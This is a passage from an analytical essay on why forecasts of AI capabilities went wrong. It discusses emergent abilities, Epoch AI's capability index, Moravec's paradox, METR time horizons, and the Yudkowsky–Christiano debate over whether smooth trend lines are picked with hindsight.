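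In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that strict scores are often the ones people care about. Someone who asks what 15 + 23 is wants 38. Giving 37 partial credit because it is perhaps closer than −2.591 is arbitrary and not much use. Wei added that changing the score doesn't always remove the jump. When models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply, and on another task several partial-credit scores all rise at the same model size. Researchers had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations using models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but some other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

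Other researchers raised the same objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump or when.

For forecasters, Li's objection matters more than whether the jumps are "real". Schaeffer and colleagues convincingly explained the arithmetic results after the fact, but a forecaster needs to use a smooth measure of today's models to predict how next year's will score on a strict one.

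### Attempts to predict task scores from loss

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model scores a point when it gives the correct option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. If the correct option gets 40% and three wrong ones get 20% each, the model scores the point. If one of the wrong options gets 45%, the model loses the point, even though the correct option still has 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability on each wrong option will change as models grow, which can't be inferred from the loss on the correct option.

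Lourie and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that scores on most tasks follow no predictable scaling law. Some scores jumped, some fell before rising and some had no trend. Where a law did hold, changing the training text or the test set could alter it. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie's team found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and choosing the score carefully reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

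Other evidence also suggests that some jumps don't come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Du and colleagues, which found that abilities appear when the loss falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains when the scores are continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps are hard to explain by strict marking, because the measures have no right answers.

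Other results are more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a pattern in which models with the same perplexity, another way of expressing loss, have the same abilities, even when nobody could predict those abilities beforehand. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which task accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, provided the researchers control how they train the models. But it notes that later training, for example to follow instructions, can change task scores substantially even when the compute used for initial training stays the same.

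This puts outside forecasters at a disadvantage. A developer can train a series of small models with one method and extrapolate the results to a large one. An outsider has to compare finished products from several companies, which used different data and methods and may not have published either. Even researchers with good access find prediction hard. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge because the curves take so many shapes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

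### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks into one measure instead of predicting individual tasks. A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, as Ho and colleagues point out, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Their designers could delay this by including both very easy and very hard questions, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that few questions would then be near any given model's level, which makes the results noisier.

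The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Taking log-odds of both sides gives

log(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D),

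so the ECI is a log-odds scale on which each benchmark has its own starting point and its own slope. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their scores on B show how far apart the models are, and this makes it possible to compare tests A and C, which no model has taken together. Epoch AI repeats this across 41 benchmarks. The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two.

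A benchmark's slope determines how fast it saturates. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row below adds how long scores on each would take to rise from 20% to 80% if the best models kept improving at their recent pace of 14 points a year.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
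| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |

The same steady progress looks gradual on WeirdML but like a breakthrough on ARC-AGI. People who follow news about one benchmark could get a very different idea of the pace of AI progress from people who follow the other.

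Some of the ECI's smoothness is a real finding. Epoch AI fits the index without using systems' release dates or compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time. In Ho and colleagues' version, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models, the best models' capability still rose roughly linearly. The capability estimates also correlated strongly with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fitted data (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

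But averaging over many tests also hides differences that matter. The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model could improve suddenly at one kind of task while its score on the index barely changed. The fit is also weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, forecasters who rely on it will expect models to do well on them later than they actually do.

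### What a better scale can't fix

A threshold that matters to people still matters when the curve underneath it is smooth. A program that gets nine of ten steps right may be useless to someone who needs the tenth. Windows on Theory adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it, so a forecaster may have no smooth measure for predicting when a model will succeed.

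This reply seems right about timing, but a better scale still helps because it shows whether models are improving while their scores stay flat. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers treated the flat score as evidence of a limit in the model's design. If they had found a smoother measure that was improving, they would have had a reason to try a larger model first, though they still wouldn't have known how much larger it needed to be.

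A more serious problem is that several scales can fit the same past scores and imply different future ones. If the odds grow at a constant rate, the benchmark that went from 5% to 10% reaches 69% after four more years. The result is different if the benchmark gives no partial credit and the loss falls by a constant percentage every year, as it would under a power law with steadily growing compute. The score is then e^(−k × loss), so minus its natural logarithm also falls by a constant percentage, in this case from 3.00 to 2.30, or 23%. After four more years it is 0.80, and the score is 45%. Both curves fit the two known scores exactly. After one more year they differ by only two points, 19% against 17%, which is too little to tell them apart on most benchmarks, but after four years they differ by 24.

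Forecasters who reason from S-curves can also overshoot. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% when the survey opened to 72% after OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters had argued that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. A logistic curve is still rising at about four fifths of its maximum rate at 72%, but at only about two fifths at 88%. Some tests have faulty questions that keep the best possible score below 100%, although Epoch AI doubts that this explains why the forecast was too high.

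The ECI's trend hasn't stayed straight either. Ho and colleagues tested their data for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, but the growth of METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount in the same year. A forecaster who fitted a line to the index at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

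## The view that forecasters judged difficulty by human standards

People usually judge a task's difficulty by how much talent or study it takes a person, so they consider grandmaster-level chess harder than recognising a cup and picking it up. On this view, experts applied the same standard to machines, so they expected computers to take a long time to manage tasks that require rare talent or years of training, and were surprised when it happened early.

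### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic warning against judging difficulty by human standards. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recounts that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable.

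Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting" and explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We don't notice how impressive the older skills are because everyone has them. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec added that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in copying only the conscious surface of thought, since most of what we call intuition is unconscious.

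He also estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. So a computer's ability relative to a person's can differ by a factor of a trillion between two skills that the same person has.

Moravec noted that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and forecast that, at that rate, computers would make up a millionfold deficit in forty years. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares improving computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

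Moravec's paradox is more useful for showing why human standards mislead than for predicting which tasks will be hard for machines. Moravec expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and reasoning robots with most human abilities only in the 2030s. Instead, language models were writing essays and computer programs while robots still struggled in kitchens. Conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, turned out to be much easier for machines than hand-eye coordination.

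His hardware estimates also needed adjusting afterwards. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he calculated that chess machines reached champion level with about a thirtieth of a human brain's processing power. He suggested that Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. That may be right, but forecasters would have needed to know that figure beforehand to use it to predict when Kasparov would lose.

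### Chess, Go and Hofstadter's change of mind

Some of the founders of computing treated chess as a test of general intelligence. According to *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, Claude Shannon hoped in 1949 that computer chess would help researchers attack more significant problems. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov said that he sometimes saw deep intelligence and creativity in its moves, and suggested that human players had intervened. He was judging the machine as he would a person, for whom such moves would take creativity. Go later replaced chess as the game that seemed to need intuition, because it has too many possible moves for a program to search them all.

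The ratings of the best chess programs rose steadily. AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten or more years of earlier progress, and the largest it noted, in 2008, equaled four years. The Deep Blue match seemed momentous mainly because of what people thought chess required.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter famously changed his mind about AI. In an interview quoted by the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, he said he had thought anything remotely like a human mind was "hundreds of years" away. But computers got better at translation, then at answering difficult questions, and even at writing poetry. The fall of these "unreachable goals" caught him "off guard". His remarks are good evidence that he was surprised, but weaker evidence of why, because they don't show that he had judged the difficulty of translation or poetry by how hard people find them.

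### Misjudging the order in which tasks fall

People who judge difficulty by human standards can get the order of AI achievements wrong, expecting machines to do tasks that are easy for humans before hard ones, which is the error Moravec's paradox describes. They can also misjudge how long a system will take to go from novice to champion at a single task, an error the paradox doesn't cover.

If this mistake were common, experts should have expected useful robots too early and intellectual achievements too late. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasts that AI Impacts collected from researchers in 2016 partly fit this pattern. Robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language, including programming, progressed faster. But progress in games was also slower than expected, although games reward talent and practice. The medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and the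 solutions to famous open problems fit the explanation better, since both take rare talent.

Benchmarks show the same mismatch. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, placed groups of people on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues by treating each group as another AI model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts in scientific fields. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests.

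The researchers got the expected order after removing eight benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty disagreed. The original result arose partly because there were no scores for average people on the hardest tests. But the researchers chose the remaining benchmarks partly because human and AI difficulty agreed on them, so the corrected order is not strong evidence that one scale fits both people and machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and beyond.

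### From novice to champion

A forecaster might get the order of difficulty right and still expect a long wait between a mediocre performance and an excellent one. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that this wait could be very short. People tend to picture a scale of intelligence with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superhuman minds, the two are almost next to each other. Their brains have the same major parts and differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee's. If getting from one to the other takes correspondingly little engineering, AI will seem to make little progress for a long time and then pass the whole human range very quickly.

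Hofstadter disagreed when he saw this diagram at a conference in 2006. He thought Einstein should be far to the right.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives two replies. The first is that people's performance varies enormously. In one mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The second is that similar brains don't imply a small engineering problem. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Runners' bodies also have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

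AI Impacts has also estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in particular tasks.

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner to top or near-top human level | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957–2006 |
| Go | less than 19 years | more than 30 years | before 1987–2017 |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years | 1956–1994 |
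| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years | 1998–2018 |
| ImageNet | more than 14 years | 3 years | 2012–2015 |

In all four games, AI took much longer to cross the human range than to reach it, which contradicts the narrow-range argument, though the dates are approximate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) counts the crossing from a program whose rating of about 800 has no clear source. It counts the crossing as complete when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating, rather than at Deep Blue's victory nine years earlier. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) knew only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987.

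The end points vary too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) stops at a match in which the program Chinook drew six games against the champion, who then withdrew because of illness. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) stops when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at the video game, which didn't prove that it was better than every human player. But none of these problems could account for the difference between decades and a few years.

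Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's argument much better. However, the short time AI took to cross the human range depends on how AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) defined that range. Five people who tried the task without training had a median accuracy of 81%, while an annotator who had practised on hundreds of images reached 94.9%. The range was narrow partly because even the untrained people had been looking at objects since birth, whereas a chess beginner has only just learned the rules.

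Even the last part of the human performance range can take AI a long time to cross, as in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that eye doctors identify from images of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that in 1996 the first automated system detected 88% of cases, compared with 82% for the average specialist. However, it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy patients, compared with 95% for the specialist. Google's system matched specialists overall in 2016. Johnson gives the time taken as about ten years, although those dates are twenty years apart.

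In recent tests, language models seem to have crossed the range of human skill quickly. On the technical benchmarks that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab kept, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. That is about three years from average to expert, but most of the human groups had only two to four scores each.

The number of years machines take to cross the human range also depends on both how wide the range is and how fast machines improve. If hardware doubled every two years during the 49 years that chess took, that was about 24 doublings. At the recent rate for training compute, one doubling every 5.2 months, 24 doublings would take less than 11 years. The comparison is rough, since chess programs also improved through better software and used their computing power differently. Still, it suggests that forecasters can't safely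 assume newer tasks will take decades because chess did, even if the human ranges are equally wide.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best quantitative test of human difficulty as a guide to difficulty for AI, because it depends directly on how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, took people a few seconds. One of the longest was to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, which took eight hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR later added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a current total of 228.

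METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours. For the 29% of current tasks without enough valid attempts, it uses an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR records whether each attempt succeeds, regardless of how long it takes.

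METR then fits a logistic curve for each model. If p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task and h the model's 50% time horizon, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. METR therefore reads off the horizon at the point where the curve crosses 50%.

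For example, suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6 when lengths are in doublings.

| Human time for the task | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. As with the ECI, the fit doesn't use release dates, so it can't create the trend over time.

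### How well human time predicts AI success

The time humans needed to complete a task predicted AI performance well on METR's original tasks. The logarithm of that time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models (R² ≈ 0.8). But Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same length could differ widely in difficulty for AI. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, than on tidier tasks of the same length, although performance on both improved at similar rates.

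The time a task takes also depends on who does it, so calling something a "one-hour task" means little without saying who would need an hour. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict, but was worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

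*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested the method more thoroughly, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, every doubling of human time, t, makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log t with a flexible curve, f(log t), which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. They estimated one curve for all the systems, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

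The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic plot. A small improvement in a model can move its horizon from one end of the flat range to the other.

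Nguyen and Fithian checked that they weren't just fitting noise by predicting results for families of tasks left out of the fit. Their two new statistical models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed, and the researchers do not dispute the exponential trend.

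They also found that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability given by the straight-line fit, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore tends to solve some one-hour tasks reliably and fail others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. Something other than human time must often determine which tasks a model can do.

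When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each system's overall ability, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. It is unclear whether the nearly straight relationship will continue for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours.

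### Comparisons across kinds of task

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success much less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to measure time horizons for understanding videos, where human time and AI success had only a low correlation. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of work tasks.

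Using ordinary computer programs through a screen falls somewhere in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on such tasks and found that 76.3% of those taking a skilled person more than two hours were hard for the agents. So were 44.4% of those taking less than 30 minutes, often because the agents had trouble with what was on the screen. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can fail at some tasks that are quick for people, such as simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, and can quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time.

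Human difficulty is therefore a usable guide to what a model can do within one kind of task, but a poor one across different kinds. If a model can do most programming tasks that take people an hour, forecasters can reasonably expect it to do two-hour programming tasks next, provided they are similarly tidy. They have much less reason to expect it to manage an hour of video analysis or housework, or to assume that it can't prove a theorem because most programmers can't.

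## The view that smooth lines are chosen after the fact

Another view is that forecasters often had no smooth line to use, though the explanations so far assume they did. Analysts can plot hundreds of quantities in AI, on several scales and over any period they like. Some of the graphs will be straight, and people remember those. A graph was no help to a forecaster if nobody had identified it beforehand as the one that mattered.

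Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in the autumn of 2021, in online conversations with Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it doubled in a single year, so people would see fast growth well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected the economy to stay on its usual course until a system appeared that could end the world. Each thought the history of technology supported him.

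### Yudkowsky's case against trend lines

The first conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano concerned Christiano's essay arguing that merely powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky granted that almost everything has a precursor. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers also built earlier machines, but none that flew 80% slower. A historian can always find some quantity that rose continuously, even when the quantity people cared about jumped. When Christiano suggested comparing the rate of AI progress in 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky asked what quantity would go on the vertical axis.

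A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about whether people choose such graphs with hindsight. Christiano had described progress in computer Go in "stones", the head starts that weaker players receive. Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched the past for a "hindsightful metric" that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that a stone was only his name for a fixed difference in Elo rating, and that his graph dated from 2014, two years before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. That is a good answer to the charge that he invented the measure afterwards, but the graph's age doesn't show that anyone used it to make a forecast. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed by a prediction Christiano had made at the time.

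They also disagreed about what Moravec had predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations a second. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI in about 2010. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the $1,000 computer, and that this made him one of the more accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky agreed that the trend line had predicted computing power very well, but no one could tell from it which price mattered for AI.

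Yudkowsky named world GDP as one of the few smooth measures that nobody could accuse an analyst of handpicking, because it adds up more things than almost any other. For the same reason, he expected AI to barely change it until very late. If he is right, world GDP is one of the least useful measures for forecasting AI.

### One past and several futures

A small example shows how much freedom an analyst has. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in five successive years are 20%, 25%, 31%, 37% and 44%, and the same systems have time horizons of 4, 7, 13, 25 and 45 minutes. The analyst wants to know when AI will match an expert, which could mean a score of 90% or a horizon of eight hours. The table shows the results when the analyst fits a straight line to each of five quantities, counting the first measurement as year 0.

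| Quantity plotted | Fit to the past (R²) | Forecast score in year 8 | Expert level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.997 | 67% | year 11.8 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.996 | 99% | year 7.5 |
| Log-odds of the score | 0.9998 | 71% | year 12.5 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.988 | 60% | year 23.6 |
| Logarithm of the time horizon | 0.999 | – | year 7.9 |

All five lines would look convincing on a slide. The four forecasts for the score in year 5 range only from 48% to 55%, so another year of data might not help much in choosing between them. The analyst can rule out the line based on the logarithm of the score, because it passes 100% soon after year 8. The other three lines for the same benchmark still give dates spanning nearly twelve years for when AI will match an expert.

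When the analyst looks back in year 8, any score from 56% to 75%, or above 95%, will be within four points of one of the lines, so the analyst can nearly always find a scale on which progress was "on trend". More series make this easier. If ten lines each had an independent one-in-five chance of ending up close to the actual result, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real trend lines are not independent, which lowers the figure, but analysts also have far more than ten to choose from.

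Even with the series and the scale fixed, a forecast depends on the period used to fit the line. Cotra's three forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 differed only in that period, yet they ranged from 16 to 54 hours.

### Hindsight bias

People can choose the line afterwards without realizing it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the underlying bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing more. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

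Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a stalemate that ended in a peace settlement, the figures were 12% and 27%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still rated that outcome too likely. Knowing the outcome also changed which details of the account students thought relevant. Yudkowsky suspected people of doing something similar with graphs.

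Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the same bias in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students for the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the students to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given.

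These results weaken the argument that forecasters ignored a visible trend, because its proponents know how things turned out. They don't refute it, since a biased critic can still be right about a graph that was available at the time. In a comment on the first conversation, Christiano wrote that bets made in advance could correct for any hindsight bias he had, and he offered to bet Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology.

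### Christiano's reply

Christiano didn't claim that every graph is smooth. In a later discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky narrowed the discussion to two claims about what usually happens. The first is that when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are surprising and most progress doesn't come from them. The second is that many people will work on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money.

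One clever idea or a much larger budget can produce a big jump in a neglected field, because nobody has made the easy improvements yet. In a crowded field, competitors have already made them, so each new improvement is small compared with everything that came before, and many small improvements add up to a fairly smooth curve. Investors also make jumps less likely. If a system worth spending a billion dollars on is about to become possible, a slightly worse one was probably worth half a billion six months earlier, so somebody should already have built it.

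This gave Christiano a way to choose the axis in advance. He expected smooth trends in AI's usefulness and revenue in a given field, in the performance of models as they get larger, and in the computation needed to do a fixed task. In Cotra's aircraft example, Christiano would expect the cost per mile travelled to change smoothly, because many people were trying to reduce it, but not the height flown, which almost nobody was trying to increase. On this account, the Wright Flyer was a poor prototype in a neglected field, and aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment.

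It is hard to tell which fields are crowded. Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, as a jump that Christiano's view should have ruled out. By one estimate, the best comparable version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano replied that efficiency had probably improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, that few people cared about learning from so few frames, and that DeepMind did not seem to have aimed at it. If DeepMind had made a similar effort and failed, he would have given a new project of that size a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

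These points are reasonable, but Christiano made them after seeing the result. A theory that predicts smooth progress only in crowded fields is hard to test if its defenders can decide afterwards that a field wasn't crowded. Yudkowsky objected that the most powerful AI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano did commit himself on this point, agreeing that his view depended on the path to transformative AI being more crowded than language modelling was in 2021.

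He also quantified the jumps he expected to become rare, saying that within a few years he would be very surprised by a single clever innovation that helped as much as using four times the compute. When the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, it helped as much as using about 100 times the compute for English-to-German translation and 10 times for English-to-French. His prediction is the kind of claim Yudkowsky was asking for, although people would still have to agree on how to convert an innovation into an amount of compute.

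Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about spending. Christiano expected annual spending on AI and hardware research to grow from roughly $100 billion towards trillions, with AI companies earning trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Epoch AI's estimate that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year favours Christiano, though building data centres is not the same as research.

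### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano's offer to bet on anything led to very little betting, because he and Yudkowsky both forecast the near future by extending trends. Yudkowsky said that if a benchmark had two years of steady results, he wouldn't necessarily predict a break. He thought people would keep pushing its score up along the trend even if the benchmark stopped measuring the ability they cared about. He expected some trends to break upwards when somebody found a new method, but he didn't know which trends.

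Cotra proposed a bet on how many benchmarks in a basket would break upwards from their trend with model size over two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break. He had a similar worry about his own prediction that AI would pass through the human range faster and faster, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess. He said that somebody would collect the dates and Christiano would extend the new trend.

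### AI Impacts' search for jumps

Christiano denied that his examples of gradual progress were handpicked, saying that "we've been looking at all the examples we can find". AI Impacts did much of this research. In the podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (AXRP, 2021), Grace said the aim was to find out when technologies have made big jumps, how often, and in what situations.

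AI Impacts measured a jump by how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate:

size of jump in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / earlier progress per year.

If the longest bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year, and a new bridge was 1,000 metres longer than the trend predicted, the jump would equal 100 years of progress. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses logarithms. Suppose a record doubles every two years, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and then jumps to 256. The jump is five doublings, or ten years of progress. On a linear scale, the record was rising by 2 a year before the jump, so a rise of 248 is 124 years of progress. The size of a jump and the smoothness of a line therefore both depend on the scale the analyst chooses.

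AI Impacts' early page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reported that jumps of more than about ten years' progress seemed rare on measures people naturally care about. AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps at that point. Grace announced in April 2020 that the investigation had grown to 37 technological trends. Ten events had produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years' progress in at least one measure, and another 53 had produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, and about half had a jump of some kind.

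These shares probably overstate how often trends break, because AI Impacts focused on cases where people suspected a jump. Large jumps were also rare in any one year, since many of the trends cover long periods. On average, they accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend. This supports Christiano's claim that most progress is gradual, but a forecaster who ruled out large jumps would eventually have been wrong about one trend in three.

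Whether nuclear weapons were a break from the trend depends on the measure. AI Impacts found a jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. Yudkowsky had predicted in the conversations that someone could make the atomic bomb look like ordinary progress by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending.

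He also doubted that bridges and ships were evidence about AI. Cotra answered that the comparison requires only that people were trying hard to improve bridges and ships, as they are with AI. The investigation can therefore give a forecaster a starting estimate for a technology they know nothing else about, but it can't show that a particular AI trend will hold.

### The Olympiad disagreement

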